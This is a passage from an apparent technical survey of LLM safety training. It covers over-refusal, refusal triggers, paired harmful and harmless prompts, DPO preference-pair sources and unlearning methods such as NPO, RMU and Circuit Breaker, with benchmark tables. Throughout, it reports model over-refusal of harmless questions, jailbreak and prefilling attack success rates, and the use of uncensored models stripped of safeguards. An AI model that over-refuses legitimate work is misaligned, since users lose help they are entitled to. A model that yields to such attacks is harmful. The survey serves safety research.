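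| Model and prompts | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Hard prompts made the models safer but also increased over-refusal. Silently dropping them from a dataset may therefore make a model more vulnerable to attack while improving its scores on over-refusal tests. The experiment also suggests that retrying works, since the larger model gave at least one non-harmful answer in 64 attempts for all but five of the 5,000 prompts.

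### Refusal triggers

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless material. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse the request also learns to associate this material with refusal. They call these harmless cues refusal triggers. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, the triggers include "Can you help me" and "create a video".

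To extract triggers from a training set, Xue and colleagues gave each harmful request to GPT-4o. The model listed the harmless events in the request, then rewrote it with as few changes as possible to remove only the harmful content. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the rewritten request as an ordinary question, and repeated the extraction if the model didn't answer.

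They tested the triggers on models trained with a weighted loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{(x,y)\in D_h} \ell(x,y) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} \ell(x,y),$$

where $D_h$ contains harmful requests with refusals, $D_b$ contains harmless requests with helpful answers, and $\ell$ is the SFT loss on one example. Before this training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the triggers. With refusals only ($\alpha = 1$), it refused all of them. With most of the weight on harmless data ($\alpha = 0.2$), it still refused 71.4%. Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training requests, falling to 45.4% for loose paraphrases such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

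*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds triggers by masking one word of a harmful request at a time and measuring how much the model's probability of refusing changes. This identifies the words that the target model reacts to, while GPT-4o's rewriting identifies the words that are harmless. The two sets may differ, because a model can react most strongly to a word that does signal harm.

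A topic template probably makes triggers worse. Every request in the persuasion dataset is about politics and is answered with a refusal, so the model can't learn from the refusal data that politics alone is no reason to refuse. The refusal-only model's poor performance on harmless political questions fits this account. But that model refused 70.0% of XSTest's questions, compared with 63.6% of the harmless political ones, and few of XSTest's questions are about politics, so political vocabulary can't explain most of those refusals.

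Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a broader explanation. Training on one prompt affects the answer to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients, the directions in which each prompt pushes the model's parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this similarity stayed high throughout safety training between harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely sound harmful. If they are right, refusals learned from political propaganda could spread to a question about killing a Python process even when the two prompts share no words. Lu and colleagues didn't test political prompts, so this remains a guess about the persuasion experiment.

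### Reusing triggers as harmless prompts

To fix this, Xue and colleagues put the triggers back into training, paired with helpful answers. The filing cabinet then appears both in a harmful request that the model should refuse and in a harmless one it should answer. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 model.

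| Test | Before safety training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless, dangerous-sounding prompts refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe, and it still refused more harmless prompts than before safety training. With reinforcement learning instead of SFT, the loss of safety was larger: the model answered 25.3% of SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts with triggers and 8.2% with Alpaca. These figures are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases.

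The Alpaca model is a suspiciously weak comparison because it refused nearly every maths problem despite having thousands of ordinary examples in its training data. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, the model refused only about 21% of XSTest's safe questions, which ought to be harder to recognise as harmless than school maths. The advantage of triggers over a well-tuned general mix is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

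How closely the harmless prompts match the harmful ones seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with paraphrases that could drop one detail, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 safe questions to the training data, but the share of those questions that Llama-3-8B answered rose only from 79% to 84%. The questions sounded dangerous in general but weren't derived from the harmful requests in the training set.

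Developers can also produce such prompts in bulk. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) extracted people, places, objects and concepts from toxic prompts and had a language model write harmless requests around them. They kept a request only if at least one of several models refused it. When trained on 12,000 general examples, Llama-3-8B answered 45% of hard OR-Bench prompts at least in part. Adding 1,300 *FalseReject* examples raised that share to 65%, with no loss on four safety benchmarks.

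### Harmless answers from the model itself

The persuasion researchers also varied who answered the harmless prompts. They began with 5,000 SafeChain prompts and their original answers, which another model had written. Then they had Qwen3-8B answer almost all the same prompts and used WildGuard to check that it hadn't refused. After four passes, over-refusal on XSTest was 5.2% with the model's own answers and 15.2% with the other model's. Unsafe answers on the broader benchmarks increased modestly.

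The swap changed both the source of the answers and whether they had been checked, so it can't fully separate the two effects. Some evidence suggests the source mattered more. The new dataset has 4,954 rows, so the check removed at most about 1% of the model's own answers. In a separate comparison on harmless political questions, where the target model wrote the answers in both versions, adding the check made no clear difference. But the external answers may have included some refusals that a check would have caught.

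The training loss suggests why the source might matter. The model didn't learn to imitate the harmless answers. For a harmless prompt $x$ with answer $y$, training instead minimised

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they match. The answer only determines the points in the text at which this comparison happens. With external answers, many of those points lie in text that Qwen3-8B would seldom write. Its own answers hold its behaviour steady in the places it would normally reach.

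Another addition, FakeHarm, contains 11,955 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about morphine in a chemistry course or a company liquidating its assets. It sharply reduced XSTest refusals, but its 18 prompt types include all ten used in XSTest, so the model had trained on the same kinds of prompts it was tested on. The paper's text reports fewer unsafe answers than with refusals alone, but a chart caption reports an increase from near zero. An increase is more plausible, since refusal-only training had left almost no unsafe answers to remove.

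### Paired harmful and harmless prompts

The most direct way to teach a model a boundary is to show it both sides. The researchers' generator turned each harmful political request into a pair on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. For example, one pair contains a request to condemn Australia's border force and a harmless question about the role the force played in implementing the refugee policy. The researchers used about 5,000 harmless requests from these pairs for training, and built 1,539 new pairs from an earlier set of political requests for testing.

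After four passes, adding the harmless halves reduced refusals on the harmless side of the test pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals on the harmful side also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered 443 more harmless questions and 64 more harmful requests, a ratio of about seven to one. That is probably a good trade for a civics tutor, but it might not be for a topic such as explosives.

A similar test after twelve passes, with checked answers, gave results in the same direction on two models:

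| Model | Harmless side refused, before and after | Harmful side refused, before and after | XSTest safe questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

The pairs corrected over-refusal on political questions but did not reduce it on XSTest. A developer who trains on one topic therefore needs paired prompts to keep the model answering harmless questions about that topic, and more general harmless data to keep it answering other harmless questions.

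The pairs may also be easier to separate than real requests. In both of the paper's printed examples, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command to argue for something. A model could do well on such pairs by answering questions and refusing commands, without recognising persuasion. Harmless commands ("Summarise both parties' positions on refugees") and manipulative questions would test whether a model does this, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately.

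## Preference pairs from the model itself and from other models

In the persuasion experiment, harmless training answers from the target model caused less over-refusal than those from another model. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for preference pairs, but measured harmful answers instead of over-refusal, and found much larger differences.

### Seven ways to build the pairs

The researchers took six base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then applied DPO with the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared pairs of model-written answers to safety-related requests. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models, as judged by GPT-4o.

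| Chosen answer from | Rejected answer from | Chosen by | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Target model | Reward model | 10% | 29% |
| SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF | Human annotators | 22% | 41% |
| Pool of 11 models | Same pool | Reward model | 25% | 39% |
| Pool of 6 models | Same pool | Reward model | 39% | 40% |
| Larger open models | Target model | Fixed rule | 47% | 68% |
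| SafeRLHF (the answer people preferred) | Target model | Fixed rule | 51% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | Target model | Fixed rule | 53% | 66% |

The fixed rule always labels the other model's answer as chosen and the target model's answer as rejected. The smaller pool contains the six target models, and the larger pool adds GPT-4o and four bigger open models.

Pairs made entirely from the target model's own answers gave the lowest rate on all six models, and the three fixed-rule methods gave the three highest. Across the six models, the rate averaged 14% with the model's own answers and 54% with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

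Wang and colleagues describe the effect as specific to safety. When they used general prompts instead, each model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness varied by no more than two percentage points. Scores on some individual benchmarks varied more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU after training with GPT-4o's answers and 43% after training with its own. On TruthfulQA, it scored 50% with GPT-4o's answers and 39% with its own.

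### Why mismatched pairs may teach style

With GPT-4o's answers as chosen, the DPO loss dropped from its starting value of 0.693 almost to zero within the first few training steps, while with the model's own answers it fell slowly. DPO scales each pair's update by $1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that pair, so a pair with a loss near zero barely changes the model. This factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.01 once the loss reaches 0.01, a fiftieth of its initial value. Most of the 10,000 pairs in the GPT-4o run may therefore have had almost no effect on the model.

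To find out why these pairs were so easy, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and nearly all of the target model's close to 0. When the target model wrote both answers, the scores overlapped. The researchers conclude that a model trained on easily separated pairs can lower its loss by picking up GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes an answer harmful.

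Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a cue can be. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. A stylistic feature $f$, such as the use of bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and $p_r$ of the second's. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the two answers, identifies the chosen one with accuracy

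$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If the first model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the second in 10%, the accuracy is 90%. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the gap comes from how the two models write. In a mixed pool, a model that often uses bullet points writes some of the chosen answers and some of the rejected ones, so the cue weakens. If one model writes both answers, the cue disappears unless the judge favours bullet points. The formula fits the broad order of results in the table, including the fairly good result for human-labelled pairs, whose two answers came from the same group of models.

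Even a weak cue could have a large effect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that DPO would produce if training minimised the loss completely:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and the rejected answers. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. An answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones would gain a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, over an answer equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this, but the formula has no way to tell whether an answer is more common because it is safe or because GPT-4o tends to phrase things that way. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes a similar point with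 a simplified version of DPO, in which any feature that happens to predict the winner can lower the loss.

Curci and colleagues tested the idea on general tasks, with a larger model's answers as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small model, gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks when trained on answers from many models, ranked by a judge model, but lost 0.1 points when trained on answers from just two. On maths problems, a classifier using only 11 formatting features, not including length, perfectly distinguished the answers of one pair of models. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average score of three of the four models tested, though by less than the judged data did. Mismatched pairs therefore seem to be a general problem with DPO. Wang and colleagues may have missed this problem outside safety because their benchmarks mostly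 test what a model knows, which 10,000 preference pairs would hardly change.

### Attempts to remove the cue

Wang and colleagues looked for the cue in the pairs that contrast SafeRLHF's preferred answers with the target model's own. The target model's answers were longer, so the researchers matched the average lengths. Those answers also contained leftover formatting, such as "User:" and stray input markers, which the researchers deleted. Answers from the two sources also differed in how closely they addressed the prompt, so the researchers kept only pairs in which GPT-4 scored both answers as equally relevant.

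| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Average lengths matched | 49% |
| Formatting debris removed | 60% |
| Relevance scores matched | 53% |

None of the changes made much difference. But the researchers tried them one at a time, and the classifier experiments suggest that two authors differ in many ways at once, so removing one cue leaves the others. The style explanation is still plausible but hasn't been tested directly. To test it, someone could have the target model rewrite GPT-4o's answers in its own words, then check whether the pairs become harder to separate and the trained model becomes safer.

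The classifier's results also suggest that pairs can be too hard to separate. When the researchers plotted attack success against the classifier's loss across models and methods, the safest models were those trained on moderately separable pairs. Where the classifier could barely tell the two answers apart, the answers may have been equally safe or the labels inconsistent. This pattern is only a correlation, since the methods also differed in who wrote the answers and whether anyone compared them.

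### Which answer caused the problem

These results don't show that negative examples should come from the target model. In the three worst methods, the rejected answers came from the target model and only the chosen answers came from elsewhere. In the human-labelled pairs, neither answer came from the target model, yet training on them worked better than those three methods on all six models.

To isolate the effect of where negative examples come from, a researcher would keep the target model's good answers as the chosen ones and replace its bad answers with another model's. None of the seven methods does this. The results show that preference pairs work poorly when the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources.

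Whether the two answers were compared could also explain these results. In the four better methods, a person or a reward model compared them, while in the three worst nobody did. The target models had already had some safety training, so some of their rejected answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have penalised those too, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model methods that add a reward model. Results for these versions would help to separate the two explanations, but the full table of safety results omits them.

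There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from rejected answers that nobody has selected. Pan and colleagues analysed DPO with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers freshly sampled from the current model. Early in training, the average push from the rejected answers is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

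The pushes cancel because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The training is then approximately SFT on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A random sample of the model's own answers therefore gives almost no information about what to avoid. A person or a model has to pick out the bad ones, as the reward model did in Wang and colleagues' best method.

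This approximation works only while the model barely distinguishes the two answers. If it had held for the GPT-4o pairs, training would have resembled SFT on GPT-4o's answers. Those were presumably mostly refusals, so training on them should have made the models refuse more. The high attack success rates suggest that the loss collapsed before this could happen, and a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer has become more likely.

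### Borrowed refusals

The Chinese video company Bilibili varied only the chosen answer when it trained its Index-1.9B chat model (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*). The rejected answer always came from the model after SFT. The chosen answer was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training on the model's own refusals had neither effect. Li and colleagues give no figures for the difference, but they attribute it to the human refusals' high perplexity, which means the model assigned them low probability.

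Here the borrowed answers caused too much refusal, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment they left the models answering too many harmful requests. The two findings may not conflict. Bilibili's borrowed answers were all refusals, while SafeRLHF's preferred answers may include some that were only less harmful than the alternative. Wang and colleagues also didn't check whether their models refused harmless requests.

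A borrowed refusal may fail because it is formulaic, regardless of who wrote it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful prompts with one of three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a natural safe reply written for each prompt. The models learned both fixed texts almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave them in response to new harmful prompts. The gradient from the fixed refusal (58.6) was about as large as the one from the unrelated sentence (54.4) and eight times as large as the one from natural replies (7.3), which suggests that learning a stock refusal is much like memorising any other sentence.

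The natural replies also made models safer under SFT. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 10.5% of AdvBench prompts after training on them, compared with 18.3% after training on the original safety answers. But further fine-tuning raised the rates to 70.1% and 73.2%, so the natural replies offered little lasting protection. The replies came from a related, instruction-tuned model. This suggests that an answer can help without coming from the target model if it suits the prompt and reads like something the target model might write.

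### How reliable the safety scores are

Wang and colleagues tested each model on the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. They call this a jailbreaking test, but the only prompt they print is a plain request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-7B scored 29% with its own answers, 39% with the 11-model pool and 66% with the GPT-4o pairs (lower is better). With 100 prompts, the 29% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the lead over the pool could be chance, but the lead over the GPT-4o pairs is far too large for that. All six models did better with their own answers than with the pool, which is more convincing than any single comparison, though Qwen2-7B's lead was only three points.

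The lead over the pool also depends on the scoring method. The researchers report a second score that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase:

| Model and pairs | GPT-4o as judge | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, own answers | 10% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B, pool of 11 models | 25% | 42% |
| Llama-2-7B, GPT-4o against own | 53% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, own answers | 1% | 28% |
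| Mistral-7B-v0.1, human-labelled | 4% | 90% |

When scored by keyword search, the 11-model pool did at least as well as the model's own answers on every model. GPT-4o's scores are probably closer to the truth, because a keyword search can miss refusals that don't contain phrases like "sorry" or "I cannot". For example, when asked for the exploit script, the version of Llama-2-7B trained on its own answers replied, "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform". Any tendency of GPT-4o to favour its own style should also have helped the models trained on its answers, yet they scored badly. The three fixed-rule methods have the worst averages by both measures, so the evidence against mismatched pairs is much stronger than the evidence for preferring a model's own answers to a varied pool.

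The experiment doesn't test for over-refusal, so the safest models in the table may simply refuse too much. The general benchmarks can't rule this out, because the researchers ran them on models trained with different prompts. The paper also doesn't report attack success rates from before DPO, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

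### Chosen answers matter more on general tasks

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, after a reward model had ranked five answers to each prompt. They evaluated the model on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

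| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen answer raised the score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by at most 2.9. The researchers also tested their prediction that DPO with fixed chosen answers and fresh rejected ones behaves like SFT. This version of DPO scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the chosen answers alone.

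These results suggest that developers should spend more effort on good answers than on bad ones, but the findings may not apply to safety training. Pan and colleagues tested conversation, knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and maths, but not responses to harmful requests. Rejected answers to those requests can differ in kind, from a phishing email to a perfectly good refusal, while a mediocre answer to a general question is still an answer.

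They also varied quality more thoroughly than source. When they sampled rejected answers from the target model and mixed them into the data at a rate of 10%, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. So the source of the rejected answers may matter even where their quality hardly does, as long as the chosen answers are good.

### When a model's own answers are not the best choice

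Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared pairs of the target model's own answers with pairs of other models' answers stored in UltraFeedback. Both answers in a pair came from the same source, and the same preference model labelled all the pairs, so the comparison avoids the mismatch in Wang and colleagues' worst methods. The researchers trained each model with two rounds of DPO and sampled new answers from it before the second. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 score in the first round, and in the second round for models first trained on stored answers.

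| Model | Round 1, own answers | Round 1, stored answers | Round 2, own answers | Round 2, stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 | +12.8 | +0.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.5 |

Llama-3, which had already had extensive training on preferences, learned more from its own answers. Phi-2, the smallest of the three models, got worse when trained on its own answers. Zephyr did best when trained first on stored answers and then on its own, scoring 33.3, compared with 19.2 after two rounds on its own answers.

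Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, the model rarely gives good answers and needs varied examples from elsewhere; in the second, it already gives some good answers and needs high-quality examples. To test this, they trained Zephyr on Llama-3's answers, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. Zephyr gained 5.4 points when it trained on Llama-3's answers in the first round, and 8.6 when it trained on them in the second round, after a first round on stored answers.

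A preference model selects the training data by comparing the target model's answers with the stored ones and choosing whichever source wins more often. This rule usually worked. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when it selected another such round for a gain of 5.5 points, although stored answers would have gained 8.5.

The study measured general helpfulness, not safety, but the same logic could apply to refusals. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had seen 50,000 safety examples before DPO, so their own samples probably included some decent refusals for the reward model to choose. A model that almost always complies would produce few. There is also some evidence that outside samples help in safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender model together, reports that off-policy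 samples made training much more stable than on-policy samples alone.

Training on self-generated pairs can fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model and its predecessor from complying with harmful requests. Two used pairs from outside datasets, one of them with about 28,400 pairs, and the third used pairs the model had generated itself. None reversed the model's compliance. The developers warn that when a model is strongly inclined to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can appear to succeed on the training pairs without changing the model's behaviour. They advise checking the answers the model writes.

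## Unlearning with harmful answers taken from an uncensored model

Unlearning penalises harmful answers directly, rather than comparing them with better ones as in a preference pair. Developers therefore need harmful answers, which a safety-trained model rarely writes. One source is an uncensored model, which is a model with its safeguards removed. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to unlearn 100 answers from an uncensored model and found that both also became much safer on requests outside the training data. They call this the ripple effect.

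The researchers randomly split HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3, wrote the harmful answer, and GPT-4o wrote a refusal that gave reasons. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and replaced the unsuitable ones. They added 1,000 harmless conversations to the training data to preserve the target models' general abilities, but they didn't include any jailbreaks. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

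### Negative preference optimization

The simplest way to unlearn an answer is gradient ascent, which runs SFT in reverse. It minimises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the harmful answers. This quantity has no lower limit, and the push against an answer doesn't weaken once the answer's probability is negligible. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained this way soon lost their general abilities and wrote gibberish.

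Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta \log \rho(y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the same probability ratio as in DPO. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each answer has a weight:

$$W(y) = \frac{2\,\rho(y)^{\beta}}{1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}}$$

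At the start $\rho$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods suppress the answer equally strongly. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight falls towards zero and training gradually stops suppressing it.

The constant $\beta$ determines how soon this happens. When a harmful answer has become 10,000 times less likely, its weight is about 0.02 with $\beta$ at 0.5, but still 0.57 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The probability of a 200-token answer falls this far when the probability of each token falls by only about 4.5%, so a small $\beta$ makes unlearning much more thorough. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

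The ripple-effect study uses a version called Safe Unlearning, which adds SFT on the refusals and on the harmless conversations. Without the refusals, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition such as "useruseruser". Without the harmless conversations, Llama-3.1's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

### RMU and Circuit Breaker

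Two other methods work on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer converts the text into. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the representation of each token in a harmful text towards a random vector and keeps the representations of harmless text close to those of the original model. The later layers then receive little usable information when the model begins processing harmful content.

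Circuit Breaker, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaces the random vector with a simpler goal. If $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_\theta$ are the representations of a harmful text in the original and the trained model, it minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_\theta)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the loss has no further effect. A second term keeps the vectors for harmless text close to their original values. Neither method specifies what the model should write instead, and models trained with Circuit Breaker often answer harmful requests with nonsense.

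Zou and colleagues also took their harmful answers from an uncensored model. If the target model already refuses well, a harmful request may activate its refusal mechanism instead of the processes that produce harmful text. They therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the answer, which can make the uncensored model's answers useful even for a target model that would normally refuse.

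### The same harmful answers with different losses

The table shows the success of ten handwritten jailbreaks on the 100 unseen requests, alongside refusals of XSTest's safe questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1, attack success | Llama-3.1, safe questions refused | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 67.8% | 4.0% | 74.2% | 2.8% |
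| SFT on refusals | 54.3% | 4.4% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 24.1% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 2.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 29.6% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.2% | 35.6% | 0.4% | 24.4% |

Training against only 100 harmful answers almost eliminated successful jailbreaks in several cases, and the protection was nearly as strong on unseen requests as on the training ones. For Llama-3.1 with Safe Unlearning, the attack success rate was 0.1% on training requests and 0.8% on unseen ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found similar effects in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. General knowledge hardly declined, with Llama-3.1's MMLU score falling from 67.8 to 67.4.

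SFT looks poor here partly because the training data contained only 100 plain requests with refusals, while the tests disguised the requests. When attackers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the SFT version of Llama-3.1 continued it 88% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' SFT, which included such openings in its training prompts, resisted these attacks far better. The comparison therefore shows that penalising harmful answers works very well with a small dataset, but not that SFT is generally a weak defence.

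Every method except SFT used the same harmful answers from the uncensored model, so their source can't explain the differences in over-refusal among these methods. The two versions of DPO also used the same refusals, yet on Llama-3.1 a smaller $\beta$ cut the attack success rate from 24.1% to 0.2% and raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 35.6%. Circuit Breaker, which used the same harmful answers, had an over-refusal rate of 5.2%. The loss and its settings can therefore matter as much as the data.

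It is less clear which features of a loss cause over-refusal. On Llama-3.1, the two worst results come from methods that combine a strong penalty on harmful answers with training on refusals. This combination seems a natural explanation, because the penalty makes harmful answers less likely and the training shifts that probability to refusals. But the target model evidently matters too, since Safe Unlearning also combines the two on Mistral, where it refused fewer safe questions than Circuit Breaker did.

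Over-refusal is also harder to measure for Circuit Breaker. If it wrongly reacts to a harmless question, the result may be gibberish, which a search for refusal phrases would miss. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked for improbable text when they tested it on 500 harmless requests from WildChat. They couldn't have used XSTest for this, because they had put its questions in their harmless training data. Circuit Breaker raised refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

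### Why forgetting spreads

Jailbreaks vary widely in wording, but the answers they are meant to extract are much alike. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give this as the main reason penalising answers works better than teaching refusals. They plotted the target models' representations in two dimensions. Plain harmful requests formed one cluster, but adding a jailbreak moved them into new clusters, where a model that had learned to recognise plain requests might miss them. Harmful answers clustered together, apart from harmless ones, even when they concerned different crimes.

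A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate clusters, so an experiment by Zou and colleagues is better evidence. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless answers by their internal representations. Stopping Llama-3-8B whenever the classifier detected harm reduced the average success rate of five kinds of test from 32.6% to 9.0%, and the model refused 6.2% of the WildChat requests. The classifier could do this only if the model's representations of harmful answers on many subjects had something in common.

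The answers also share steps. A training answer about buying a handgun under age recommends a fake ID, and so does a test answer about getting a bomb through airport security. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of this step fell below one in a million in both answers. Safe Unlearning also lowered the probability of steps that were not in the training data. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" in the phrase "criminal organization" fell from 0.510 to 0.00004.

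The third thing the answers share is their opening, since many begin with "Here are some" or "Here's a plan". Safe Unlearning made such openings extremely unlikely after a harmful request. After a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of "Here" barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928, so the model had learned to avoid the phrase only in harmful contexts. Lost openings can't be the whole explanation, because even when attackers supplied the opening themselves, neither model continued with a harmful answer to any of the unseen requests.

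Safe Unlearning evidently left much of the knowledge behind the unlearned answers in place and mainly changed when the models would use it, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word. The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge, such as how a city's water supply works or what legal uses a VPN has. After the training, Llama-3.1 still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

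The 97% is surprising because the same version of Llama-3.1 refused 29.6% of XSTest's safe questions. The likely explanation is that XSTest's questions sound dangerous, unlike most questions about water pipes. If so, Safe Unlearning left the model's knowledge largely intact but made it more sensitive to alarming words.

### Where forgetting stops

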